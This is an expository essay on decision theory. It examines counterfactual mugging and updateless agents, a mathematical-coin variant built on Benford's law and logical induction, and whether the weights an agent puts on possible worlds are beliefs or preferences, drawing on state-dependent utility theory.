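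This reply explains where the weights come from. They are the chances as the agent saw them when it compared methods, so they are equal for a fair coin and unequal for a biased one. The weights therefore also depend on when the agent made the comparison. An agent that already knew the coin had landed tails when it adopted the updateless method would give heads no weight in its prior, and it would refuse. The participant who defended this reply accepted that consequence, and thought an agent can reasonably refuse some muggings but shouldn't keep refusing new ones forever.

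Leong objected that the agent in Nesov's problem never considered the matter in advance, and said someone has to explain why it should act as if it had. He contrasted the mugging with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An agent that leaves the $1,000 learns that it was in effect committed to doing so all along, and it gets the million. In the mugging, once the coin has landed tails, an agent is better off without a commitment to pay, and it learns that it never had one by refusing.

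Higher stakes make the objection more vivid. Suppose Omega promised to save the agent's life if a coin landed heads, provided the agent would give up a hand if it landed tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the hand. Someone who thinks the agent should agree can reply that this is a good trade, because the coin could just as easily have landed heads, and then the agent's life would have been at stake. That reply is persuasive only to someone who already thinks that what could have happened should still count in the decision.

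Philosophers have discussed the same question under the names "resolute choice" and "binding". Edward McClennen defended resolute agents, which adopt the plan that looks best at the outset and carry it out even when they would choose differently if they started afresh. Some defenders of ordinary decision theory reply that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to bad results only when agents can't bind their later selves. Christopher Meacham argued in 2010 that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and he suggested rejecting it. If Meacham is right, having no chance to commit doesn't excuse an updating agent's bad result. But resolute choice doesn't supply any weights. A resolute agent uses whatever weights it had when it made the plan, equal or not.

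### Betting on Omega's coin

Another argument for paying adds a bet. Suppose that before the toss, two agents can each bet any amount on the coin at even odds. One of them will refuse Omega and the other will pay. If the refusing agent bets X dollars on heads, it ends up with X after heads and −X after tails. The paying agent bets X − 5,050 on heads, where a negative amount means a bet on tails. Its results are

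heads: 10,000 + (X − 5,050) = 4,950 + X 

tails: −100 − (X − 5,050) = 4,950 − X 

The paying agent is $4,950 ahead of the refusing agent in both worlds, whatever X is. The refusing agent can't arrange to be ahead in both, because winnings and losses at even odds cancel when the two worlds are added together. The paying agent's total across the worlds is therefore always $9,900 and the refusing agent's is always $0, so the paying agent must be ahead in at least one world.

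The even odds in this argument serve as weights, because they let an agent exchange a dollar in one world for a dollar in the other. If the bookmaker's odds matched a 99.5 per cent chance of tails, the refusing agent could arrange to finish $49.50 ahead of the paying agent in both worlds. The paying agent can finish ahead in both worlds only if the odds imply a weight on tails below 0.990, the break-even weight of the mugging. A bookmaker would offer even odds because the coin is fair, so the equal weights again come from the chance.

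The timing of the bet is also a problem. Nobody would sell the agent a bet on heads at even odds after the toss, and an agent that knew early enough to place the bet could instead have committed itself to paying.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Omega can also ask for money whichever way the coin lands. LessWrong's entry calls this version the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and credits it to Leong and a user called Cousin_it, who each thought of it independently. After heads, Omega tells the agent the result and asks for $100. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. After tails, it does the same with heads and tails swapped. An agent can pay or refuse after each result, so there are four policies.

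| Policy | Heads world | Tails world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay after either result | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse after either result | $0 | $0 |

An updating agent that has seen heads may regard paying the $100 as a pure loss, because the prize depends on what it would have done after tails. If it reasons the same way after tails, it refuses to pay in both cases and gets nothing. An agent that pays in both gets $9,900 in the actual world. This example persuaded Leong that agents should evaluate whole policies instead of individual acts.

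This version of the mugging can't show that the worlds deserve equal weight. Always paying beats never paying whichever way the coin lands, so it is better at any weights, even 1 and 0. The weights matter only for the two policies that pay after one result and refuse after the other. An agent that puts more than 0.990 of its weight on one result does best by paying only after the other. The threshold is the same as in the original mugging because the stakes are the same.

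One critic argued that an updating agent can pay in the symmetric game while caring only about its own world. The agent decides the same way after heads as it would after tails, so the two choices will almost certainly match. The critic compared them with the choices of two identical agents in separate rooms, each deciding whether to cooperate with the other. Those agents will choose the same way even if one room has green walls and the other blue, and hearing "heads" or "tails" should make no more difference than the colour of the walls. An agent that has seen heads can therefore treat its own payment as settling what it would have done after tails, and so as bringing it $10,000 in the actual world. In the original mugging, paying after tails brings nothing in the actual world, so an agent can consistently pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original one.

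Leong agreed that paying in the symmetric game does not commit an agent to paying in the original, but he still thought it undermines the strongest objection to paying, the principle that an agent should consider only worlds that fit what it knows. To weaken the link between the agent's choices after heads and after tails, he suggested that Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. Paying after either result still dominates refusing, with gains of $9,900 and $9,800, but the agent can no longer automatically infer one choice from the other. The change probably weakens the link only a little, since an agent willing to pay $100 for $10,000 will usually pay $200 as well.

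How closely the choices are linked also depends on what the agent supposes when it considers paying. In functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless approach, the agent supposes that its decision procedure gives a certain output. *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition, which is mathematically false if the procedure actually gives a different output. The essay raises the alternative of supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible. In the symmetric game, however, this could mean the kind of agent that pays whenever Omega asks, or the kind that pays after heads. The prize after heads depends on the payment only under the first reading.

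### Giving the other world a reduced weight

An agent could also give ruled-out worlds some weight, but less than they had in its prior. Let d be the share of its prior weight that a ruled-out world keeps. An updating agent has d = 0 and an updateless agent has d = 1. After a fair coin lands tails, the agent pays if

d·g > c, or d > c/g. 

At Nesov's stakes, d only has to exceed 0.01. An agent that counts the heads world at a fiftieth of its original weight still pays, because the prize is worth $200 to it. If Omega instead offers $101 in return for $100, d has to exceed 100/101, or about 0.990, so an agent that discounts the heads world by more than about 1 per cent refuses. A fully updateless agent pays in both cases.

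A person might want a partial discount because they are partly selfish. One suggestion is to divide an agent's utility function into two parts. The part about others stays the same whatever the agent observes, while the part about itself changes as the agent learns which person it is and what has happened to it. Such an agent might pay $100 after tails so that Omega would have saved a stranger's life after heads, but not so that another version of itself would have been richer. Its discount depends on who benefits, so it can't be described by a single weight on the heads world.

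Another suggestion is to reduce a world's weight according to how long ago it split off from the actual one. With a factor of a half, a world that split off at the latest chance event keeps half its weight, one that split off at the event before keeps a quarter, and so on. This makes the decision depend on events that have nothing to do with the deal. If Omega waited for six unrelated coin tosses before asking for the money, the heads world would keep only 1/128 of its weight. The $10,000 prize would then be worth about $78 to the agent, so the agent would refuse to pay.

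Partial discounting reduces the conflict between the agent's earlier and later choices without removing it. With a prize of $101, an agent with d = 0.9 values a policy of paying at 0.5·101 − 0.5·100 = 50 cents before the toss, so it would commit to paying. After tails, the prize is worth only $90.90 to it, so it refuses. This reversal happens at any prize between $100 and about $111. For an agent with d = 0, it happens at every prize above $100.

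This agent also follows a dominated policy in the symmetric game. With prizes of $101, a policy of paying after either result leaves an agent $1 better off in both worlds, but an agent with d = 0.9 that considers each request separately refuses both times and gets nothing. This happens because its weights change with the result. It favours heads after seeing heads and tails after seeing tails, and no single set of weights fits both refusals. An agent can avoid a dominated policy here with any positive weights, however unequal, as long as it uses the same ones after either result. For example, an agent that always gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.4 refuses after heads, because it compares a loss of 0.6·100 = 60 with a gain of 0.4·101 = 40.4. After tails it pays, because the loss is 40 and the gain is 60.6. It ends up with $101 in the heads world and −$100 in the tails world, which no other policy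 dominates.

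## When the coin is a mathematical fact: a case against equal weights

A mathematical coin is a fixed mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss, so it has no chances to take weights from. The participant who said that nobody knows where equal care comes from had built a problem around such a coin, with stakes so close together that the answer depends on exactly how much each world counts. The participant argued that equal weights give the wrong answer.

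### The digit problem

An agent knows a good deal of mathematics, including that a tower of five 2s, which equals 2^65536, starts with the digit 2. Omega shows the agent its source code, which begins by computing the first digit of the tower. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If the digit is odd, Omega tries to predict what the agent would do if the digit were even, and pays $9 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10. The digit is 2, so Omega asks for the money.

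| | EVEN world | ODD world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$9 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 |

The ODD world is stranger than the heads world of the original mugging. A coin could have landed the other way, but anyone who assumes that 2^65536 starts with an odd digit can derive a contradiction. The agent still needs some account of the ODD world, because it can gain the $9 only there. The problem's author builds one up in steps:

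1. The agent compares paying with refusing, given that the digit is 2. Paying loses $10 and refusing loses nothing. Since the agent is deterministic, one of these cases is the actual one and the other is already a counterfactual.
2. The agent works out what the ODD world would be like. It can't rely on Omega's source code for this, because Omega might not exist if the digit were odd. If nobody would be offering the game in that world, the agent should probably refuse.
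3. If Omega does run the same code there, it has to work out what the agent would do with an even digit. For Omega in the ODD world, that is a counterfactual too. The simplest case is the one where this counterfactual reverses the agent's own, so that Omega ends up considering the actual world.
4. The agent compares paying with refusing in the ODD world. Being an agent that pays brings $9 and being one that refuses brings nothing.

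The weights are still undetermined, and neither world can supply them. The digit is certainly even by the arithmetic of the EVEN world and certainly odd by that of the ODD world, so using either world's arithmetic would give that world all the weight. The author therefore adds another counterfactual, in which the agent doesn't know the first digit, and asks what probability the agent would then give to EVEN.

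The third step is the hardest to make precise. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which replaces Nesov's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, suggests that Omega could find the part of the agent's program that checks whether the digit is odd, replace it with the opposite answer, and run the rest. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the coin were the claim that 0 is even. A program relies on such a fact in too many places for Omega to replace just one part, so the result depends on how Omega edits the program, and the commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what the agent would have done. There is an objective answer if Omega only tests how the agent responds to being told that the digit is even, but an agent that can check the digit for itself may not believe a false report. Researchers still haven't settled the matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive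 Intelligence* (2025) describes counterfactuals about what a deterministic algorithm might have output as not yet mathematically well-defined.

### Three weights for the same world

Paying costs $10 in the EVEN world and gains $9 in the ODD world, so the break-even weight on EVEN is 9/19, or about 0.474. With equal weights, paying is worth 0.5·9 − 0.5·10 = −$0.50, so the agent should refuse.

The usual argument for equal weights is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to favor any of them. An agent that doesn't know the first digit has no obvious reason to expect an even digit more than an odd one. But it also has no obvious reason to expect any one of the nine possible digits more than another, and only four of the nine are even. Equal weights on the digits give EVEN a weight of 4/9, which makes paying worth (5/9)·9 − (4/9)·10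 = $0.56. The agent should therefore pay if it applies the principle to the nine digits, but refuse if it applies it to the two cases of even and odd.

Benford's law gives a third weight. In many collections of numbers, including the powers of 2, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). That is about 30 per cent for 1 and less than 5 per cent for 9. Adding the frequencies of 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives

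log₁₀(3/2 · 5/4 · 7/6 · 9/8) = log₁₀(945/384) ≈ 0.3911. 

| How the agent sets the weights | Weight on EVEN | Value of paying | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even and odd equally | 0.500 | −$0.50 | refuse |
| Nine digits equally | 0.444 | +$0.56 | pay |
| Benford's law | 0.391 | +$1.57 | pay |

The agent can't rescue the principle of indifference by always dividing the cases as finely as possible. There are 90 possible pairs of opening digits, from 10 to 99, and 40 of them start with an even digit, which gives 4/9 again. But if the agent cuts the range from 1 to 10 into pieces of equal length on a logarithmic scale, the fraction of pieces that start with an even digit approaches 0.391 as the pieces get smaller. The principle doesn't determine which scale to use, so the agent needs to know something about the number to choose one.

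Omega's reliability also matters more at these stakes than at Nesov's. Even with Benford's weights, paying is better only if Omega predicts correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time. Vagueness about what Omega computes in the third step can therefore change the decision even if the agent is sure of its weights.

### Why powers of 2 favour odd first digits

Any positive number can be written as 10^(k + f), where k is a whole number and f is at least 0 and less than 1. k sets where the decimal point goes, and f determines the digits. The number starts with the digit d when f lies between log₁₀ d and log₁₀(d + 1), an interval of length log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The interval for 1 runs from 0 to 0.301, and the interval for 9 runs from 0.954 to 1.

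Doubling a number adds log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103, to the exponent, so each successive power of 2 moves f the same distance around a circle of circumference 1. It never lands on the same point twice, because log₁₀ 2 is irrational. (If it equalled a fraction p/q, then 2^q would equal 10^p, which is impossible because 10^p is divisible by 5.) By the equidistribution theorem, equal steps of irrational length around this circle visit every arc in proportion to its length. In the long run, the share of powers of 2 that start with d is therefore log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

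Fewer powers of 2 start with an even digit than with an odd one because the intervals shrink as the digits rise. The interval for 2 is shorter than the one for 1, the interval for 4 is shorter than the one for 3, and so on, with 9 as an extra odd digit. Among the first 100 powers of 2, from 2 to 2^100, 39 start with an even digit.

Benford's weights still involve a kind of indifference, since they treat equal stretches of the logarithmic scale alike. But the agent now has a reason to choose that scale, because doubling moves any number the same distance along it. The theorem covers the powers of 2 as a whole, though, and doesn't establish how often even digits come up in a much thinner selection of them, such as the towers of 2s.

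### Probabilities for unsolved mathematics

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow a weight of 0.391 on a mathematical claim. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every provable statement of arithmetic follows from the axioms, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit too, even if it has never worked it out. The agent needs a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about mathematical or logical claims it hasn't worked out.

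In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a minimum standard for such a theory. They used numbers written 3↑ⁿ3, where n is the number of arrows and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow gives 3³ = 27, two give 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and three give a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. Nobody is likely ever to know the first digit of that last number. These numbers are all powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law. A program that assigns probabilities within a fixed time limit passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103, as n grows.

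A programmer could pass this test by typing in the number 0.30103. The generalised test therefore asks for the right limit on every sequence of sentences that behaves like flips of a biased coin. Roughly, a sequence is an "irreducible pattern" with probability p if no quick program can pick out a part of it where the share of true sentences strays far from p. The exact condition, for a program of k bits and the first m sentences it picks, is

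|share true − p| < c·k·√(log log m)/√m, 

where c is some constant. Truly random flips would satisfy this with probability 1 for a large enough c.

Their algorithm scores every candidate probability P on a fine grid. It uses pairs of short programs, X and Y, each of which picks out a set of sentences that includes the one in question. The algorithm looks at Q earlier sentences that are in both sets and that it has had time to prove or disprove, and it finds the share F that are true. The penalty for P is the larger of two numbers: the length of X in bits, and

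|F − P|·√Q / (length of Y · √(log log Q)). 

For each candidate P and each Y, the algorithm finds the X that gives the smallest penalty. It scores P by the largest of these penalties across all Y, and outputs the P with the lowest score. Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p. A candidate close to p does well because, whatever Y is, the X that picks out the pattern keeps the penalty low. A candidate far from p does badly because, when Y picks out the pattern, every X is either long or a poor fit. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that the algorithm passes the generalised test.

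The algorithm also passes the original Benford test if the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern, which the paper assumes without proof. The theorem concerns a limit, so it doesn't guarantee a good probability for any single sentence, and this matters because the digit problem is about one number. The towers of one to four 2s are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and three of these four start with an even digit. An agent that used them as its reference class would give EVEN a weight of 0.75 and refuse. Four cases are poor evidence, and the √Q in the penalty makes the algorithm give small samples little influence. But the agent is still assuming that towers of 2s behave like powers of 2 in general.

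The 2015 paper left open whether a program could pass the generalised test and also converge on probabilities that are consistent with each other. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that learns the frequencies of random-looking sequences and is also consistent in the limit. Each sentence is treated as a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent's probability is the price at which it would buy or sell the share. The prices must not let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited risk make unlimited profits. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for every n. A trader who sold every such share would make about 10 cents on each, on average. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents as n grows, provided that late digits of pi are hard to predict.

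Logical inductors also learn how claims are related before they can prove them. If two claims can't both be true, their prices come to total at most $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, since it is very inefficient and its guarantees hold only in the long run. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as "one answer" to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

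### Where the formula came from

Benford's law tells the agent what to expect from a power of 2, but Omega didn't have to use a power of 2. A digit of pi, for instance, would have given roughly even odds, since five of the ten possible digits are even. Omega might also have picked the tower from a list in which half the formulas have even first digits. If the agent gives probability p to a source with even parity odds and otherwise uses Benford's law, its weight on EVEN is

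0.5·p + 0.3911·(1 − p). 

This exceeds 9/19 when p is above about 0.76, so an agent should refuse if it thinks such a source is more likely than that.

The agent needs much less suspicion to refuse if Omega may have wanted an even digit. Suppose it gives probability r to Omega having chosen a formula it already knew would start with an even digit. The agent's weight on EVEN is then r + 0.3911·(1 − r), and it should refuse once r is above about 0.14. When a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* raised this worry about the digit of pi, the reply was that Omega just carries out the thought experiment and isn't trying to win. This rules out the worry by stipulation, as the word "fair" does for a coin. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explained that a mathematical coin needs the stipulation more, because a physical toss makes the result independent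 of what Omega wanted, while a formula Omega picked does not.

### Which earlier state of ignorance?

The agent in the digit problem knows that the tower starts with 2. To give EVEN a weight other than 1, it has to go back to some state in which it didn't know this, and there are many such states. It could forget the digit but remember Benford's law, or forget both. An agent that had never heard of the law might give even and odd equal weights and refuse. So might one that had worked out only the first 20 powers of 2, since exactly 10 of them start with an even digit.

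Partial knowledge of logarithms shows how much the choice of state matters. Since log₁₀(2^65536) is 65,536 times log₁₀ 2, anyone who knows log₁₀ 2 precisely enough can find the first digit by multiplying. The result is about 19,728.3018, so f is 0.3018, just above the 0.3010 at which the first digit changes from 1 to 2, and the number starts with 20035. The table shows the weight on EVEN for agents that know log₁₀ 2 rounded to different numbers of decimal places and treat all values consistent with that rounding as equally likely.

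| Decimal places known | Possible first digits | Weight on EVEN | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | all nine | 0.39 | pay |
| 5 | 9, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.31 | pay |
| 6 | 1 or 2 | 0.52 | refuse |
| 7 | 1 or 2 | 0.66 | refuse |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | refuse |

Learning more doesn't move the weight steadily towards the truth. The fifth decimal place makes paying look better than before, but the sixth reverses the decision, so an agent that commits to a policy after five places will pay, while one that waits for the sixth will refuse. At Nesov's stakes, with a break-even weight of 0.990, every agent in the table except the last would pay.

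Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, asks for a "thin" prior that is rich enough for choosing policies but doesn't take in further mathematical facts as the agent thinks longer. Otherwise the agent's goals would change each time it proved something, as an updating agent's do after a coin toss. The prior can contain some mathematics from the start. Omega can't use those facts to extract money, because the agent never gave weight to worlds where they are false. A designer could therefore include the digit in the prior, so that the agent refuses to pay, or include Benford's law without the digit, so that it pays. Benson-Tilsen also raises the possibility that a good thin prior depends partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone wouldn't determine which prior to use.

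Logical induction doesn't solve this problem. Its prices change as traders do more calculations, and afterwards there is no reliable way to recover what the prices would have been if a calculation had come out differently. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two. An agent could run the inductor for a short time, choose a policy using the prices at that point, and keep to it. But it would have to stop before the prices reflect the digit, and if it stops too early, they may be terrible.

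### Staying updateless about known mathematics

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument, based on a problem of Wei Dai's, that an agent that can prove the digit is even should still act on its earlier weights if it has an earlier state to return to. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will later face Omega. The coin is the parity of the millionth digit of pi, which the program will be able to compute but the AI can't. Deciding whether the program should pay is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half would take the bet, so it should write a program that pays despite having proved that the digit is even.

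With the digit problem's stakes, the bet would win $9 or lose $10, and an AI that used Benford's law would take it. As with the balls in Dai's urn, the program could still use what it learns whenever its answer affects no other world, for instance to win a prize for naming the parity.

The essay calls the conclusion startling, because it seems to commit the agent to helping copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. It may not go that far, since an agent that has always known that 2 + 2 = 4 never had a reason to commit to such a deal. One critic in the discussion objected more generally that an agent learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds when it sees how a coin fell, but learns which worlds belonged in the collection to begin with when it proves something. The critic thought that this breaks an assumption of updateless decision theory, and that the answer to Dai's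 problem seems to be to refuse.

Another participant doubted that the two kinds of ignorance are so different. Suppose an ordinary fact about the world is locked in a safe that the agent can open as soon as it solves a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact then feels just like not knowing the solution.

In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a commenter suggested a compromise in which agents update on what they compute but not on what they observe. Such an agent would pay after a fair coin toss and refuse after computing a digit, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that it would do badly in a world full of mathematical muggings, but saw no reason to expect many of them. The essay's author replied that there is no sharp line between computation and observation. An agent that reads the digit off a calculator, for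 example, has arguably done both. The author also replied that bargaining between agents could produce situations equivalent to mathematical muggings.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the case for a fixed prior more exact by proving that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that behaves identically without it, so modification can't be an improvement. The proof works for any fixed prior. In the digit problem, an agent with a weight of 0.5 on EVEN refuses and one with a weight of 0.391 pays, and neither wants to change itself. An agent therefore can't use consistency over time to choose between these weights.

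Consistency may not even be a good reason to keep a prior forever. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that consistency, as a standard of rationality, can conflict with learning in extreme cases. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives an example in which Omega comes back every week with the same request and the same mathematical coin. If paying once is a good deal by the agent's prior, so is paying every week. In a weekly version of the digit problem, an updateless agent with Benford's weights would count each payment as a gain of $1.57 and lose $520 a year in the actual world. The essay considers, but doesn't fully endorse, a rule under which agents eventually update on every fact. Under that rule, this agent would at some point stop paying.

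It also points out that people who analyse these problems usually take the agent's prior from the odds in the problem's description, but the digit problem states no odds, so the analyst has to supply the prior. The essay's most tentative suggestion is that weights might come from a bargain between the agent's hypotheses, in which case even a fair coin might not get equal weights. One difficulty is that the agent gets nothing in return in the world where it pays Omega, so the hypothesis for that world would have no reason to agree unless the payment were part of a larger bargain. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, describes the aim of this line of work as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

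*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids counterfactuals about mathematics. Its agent is uncertain which program its universe is running and which policy it is following itself, and it predicts the results of an action by conditioning on that action. This is a form of evidential decision theory, whose followers refuse Omega's original request once they know how the coin fell. Such an agent would presumably refuse in the digit problem too, and would not need a weight on the ODD world.

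## Is a weight a belief or a preference?

An updateless agent that pays in the digit problem gives the ODD world a weight of about 0.61. It has proved that the first digit of 2^65536 is 2, so it doesn't believe there is a 61 per cent chance that the digit is odd. The weight could be a belief the agent would have had before the calculation, or it could measure how much the agent cares about what happens in the ODD world. The agent pays on either reading, but the readings differ on what would justify the weight and what could change it.

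### Four readings

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four things that a weight on a possible world might mean. A world here is the whole history of a universe, and the weights are those an agent has before it observes anything.

The usual reading is that only one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one. Dai objects that nobody has any information about how one world came to be real, so nobody knows what those beliefs should be. It also seems arbitrary that our world is the real one, and very lucky that the real world contains life, since most possible worlds don't.

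Alternatively, every possible world is real, and the weights are the agent's beliefs about which one it is in. An agent that has observed nothing has no reason to favour one world over another. But it can't weight them all equally, because equal weights on infinitely many worlds can't add up to 1.

A weight could also be a world's degree of reality, which some people call "measure" or "reality fluid". Dai again finds it arbitrary that some worlds should be more real than others, and an agent without observations can't know which worlds are more real.

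Finally, all the worlds could be real, with the weights showing how much the agent cares about each. Expected utility calculations are compatible with this reading, because they use a weight only by multiplying it by a utility. Hilary Greaves has proposed a similar "caring measure" for the branches of a quantum measurement. Caring more about some worlds than others is arbitrary too, but people are used to values that have no further justification. Dai also describes this reading less favorably, as merely moving another hard problem into the category of "values", where it may never be solved.

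Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all four readings. Weights held before any observation should express total ignorance, yet any set of weights contains information. If an agent gives more weight to worlds that a short program can describe, for instance, somebody has to choose the programming language. Evolution may have built useful expectations into people, but the same question then arises about the expectations evolution started from. Dai leans towards the care reading because arbitrariness is least of a problem there. That reading also suits an updateless agent, which keeps weighting worlds that it knows it is not in.

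One commenter doubted that the question needed an answer. Probability works for dice, even though their motion may be fully determined, because whatever people's best predictions leave unexplained looks random to them. That may be enough for dice, but it doesn't help an agent that needs weights before it has made any predictions.

### The same choices from different weights

An agent's choices can't show how much of a weight is belief and how much is care, because doubling a world's weight has the same effect as doubling its utilities. More generally, multiplying the weight of each world by some positive number kᵢ and dividing the utilities there by the same number leaves every choice unchanged:

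wᵢ·uᵢ(π) = (wᵢ·kᵢ)·(uᵢ(π)/kᵢ) 

The table shows two agents facing the digit problem, with its loss of $10 and gain of $9.

| | Weights (EVEN, ODD) | Utility of $1 (EVEN, ODD) | Value of paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal weights | 0.39, 0.61 | 1, 1 | 0.61·9 − 0.39·10 = 1.59 |
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.78, 1.22 | 0.5·1.22·9 − 0.5·0.78·10 = 1.59 |

The second agent considers the two worlds equally likely but values a dollar about 1.56 times as much in the ODD world. Both agents pay $10 for any prize above $6.39 and refuse to pay it for any prize below that. No further deals in dollars across these two worlds would distinguish the agents. The four deals that narrowed down an agent's weights earlier were measuring the product of weight and utility.

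Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where a "state" is a world. Savage wanted to infer a person's probabilities from their choices. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that Savage's axioms yield a unique set of probabilities only if one assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't guarantee this, although two of them seem to. Roughly, one requires the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, and the other requires that its choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. The second agent in the table satisfies both, even though it values every dollar more in the ODD world. The extra value doesn't change the order of prizes there, and it makes large and small bets on ODD more attractive to the same degree.

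Baccelli describes someone who is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. Their probability for the event could be 1/3, if prizes are worth twice as much to them when it happens, though most people would conclude that it is 1/2. An example with two currencies shows how this problem can affect what we infer from real bets. Suppose the exchange rate is one to one if the event happens, but the second currency is worth twice as much as the first if it doesn't. Someone who is indifferent when the prize is in the first currency will prefer to bet against the event when the prize is in the second. From these two sets of bets, an observer who assumes that money has a constant value will infer that the same person gives the event a probability of 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

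Baccelli also points out that an observer can always rewrite an agent's positive weights on a finite list of states as equal weights by adjusting the utilities to match. Zero weights are ambiguous in a different way. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) note that someone may be indifferent to what happens in a state either because they are sure it won't occur or because they don't care which prize they get if it does. An agent that refuses Omega after tails could be ignoring the heads world for either reason.

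### Attempts to separate belief from utility

The distinction matters in medicine and insurance. *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* (Drèze, 2018) cites the common view that a medical decision should use the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities, which requires telling the two apart. Insurance raises the same problem when it covers things that money can't replace, such as health or an heirloom. Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that observation can't separate tastes from beliefs in such cases. Karni and Schmeidler replied that whether it can depends on which kinds of behaviour and comparison one is willing to consider.

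Their method adds hypothetical choices with stated probabilities. Suppose a football fan can watch a match in an open stadium or on television at home, and says in advance that he will go only if the forecast gives less than a 10 per cent chance of rain. This break-even weight reveals his relative utilities. Compared with watching at home, getting wet at the stadium must be nine times as bad as staying dry there is good. If he then sets off without hearing a forecast, his own probability of rain must be below 10 per cent. The method assumes that his actual and hypothetical preferences agree about prizes within each state, and that he takes stated probabilities at face value.

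The same method distinguishes the two agents in the digit problem. Suppose each considers what it would do if a fair coin decided which of the two worlds it was in. The agent with weights of 0.39 and 0.61 would switch to equal weights, and would then pay $10 only for a prize above $10. The agent that already had equal weights would still pay $10 for any prize above $6.39. Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes how an observer can go wrong by ignoring this difference. An insurer that attributes the wrong beliefs and utilities to a client may misjudge what the client will want after new information arrives, and may then offer a policy that the client accepts but that creates the wrong incentives.

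However, the hypothetical choices can be very strange. Karni and Schmeidler's fan must be able to compare being at the stadium in the rain with being at home in the sunshine, and they admit that it is hard to imagine an actual choice between these. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require less, using preferences under a single hypothetical probability distribution. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, so the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique answer, whereas Karni and Schmeidler's does. In the digit problem, the agent has to imagine a coin deciding whether 2^65536 starts with an odd digit. If all worlds are real, it is also unclear what the coin would decide.

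Drèze avoids hypothetical choices by considering agents that can influence events. His example is a sailor who may meet a storm that could cause minor damage or break the mast. Taking a volunteer crew makes a broken mast less likely. Suppose the sailor finds that two payments, one made if the damage is minor and the other if the mast breaks, together add the same amount to his expected utility with the crew as without it. The crew changes the probabilities, so the payments can add the same amount in both cases only if they are worth the same to him. That shows how his utilities compare in the two states, and his other choices then reveal his probabilities.

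A crew can't influence whether a storm comes, so Drèze compares "storm" with "no storm" using weather forecasts, and the weather office provides the chance of each forecast. An agent facing Omega also can't influence a coin that has already landed, let alone the first digit of a number. But no one can provide the chance that calculating the digit will give an even result, because that chance is the weight in dispute.

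Baccelli argues that an agent's beliefs can be easier to infer from its choices when it has a range of weights. Suppose an agent weights world A somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each policy by the weight in that range that makes it look worst. It gives A a weight of 0.6 when A has the worse of the two outcomes, and 0.4 when A has the better one. The rate at which it trades dollars between the worlds therefore jumps where the two outcomes are equally good, so an observer who finds the jump learns how utilities in the two worlds compare. This works only if utilities don't also depend on which policy the agent is considering. Baccelli concludes that choices alone still can't reveal the beliefs of an agent with a single set of weights and no influence over events.

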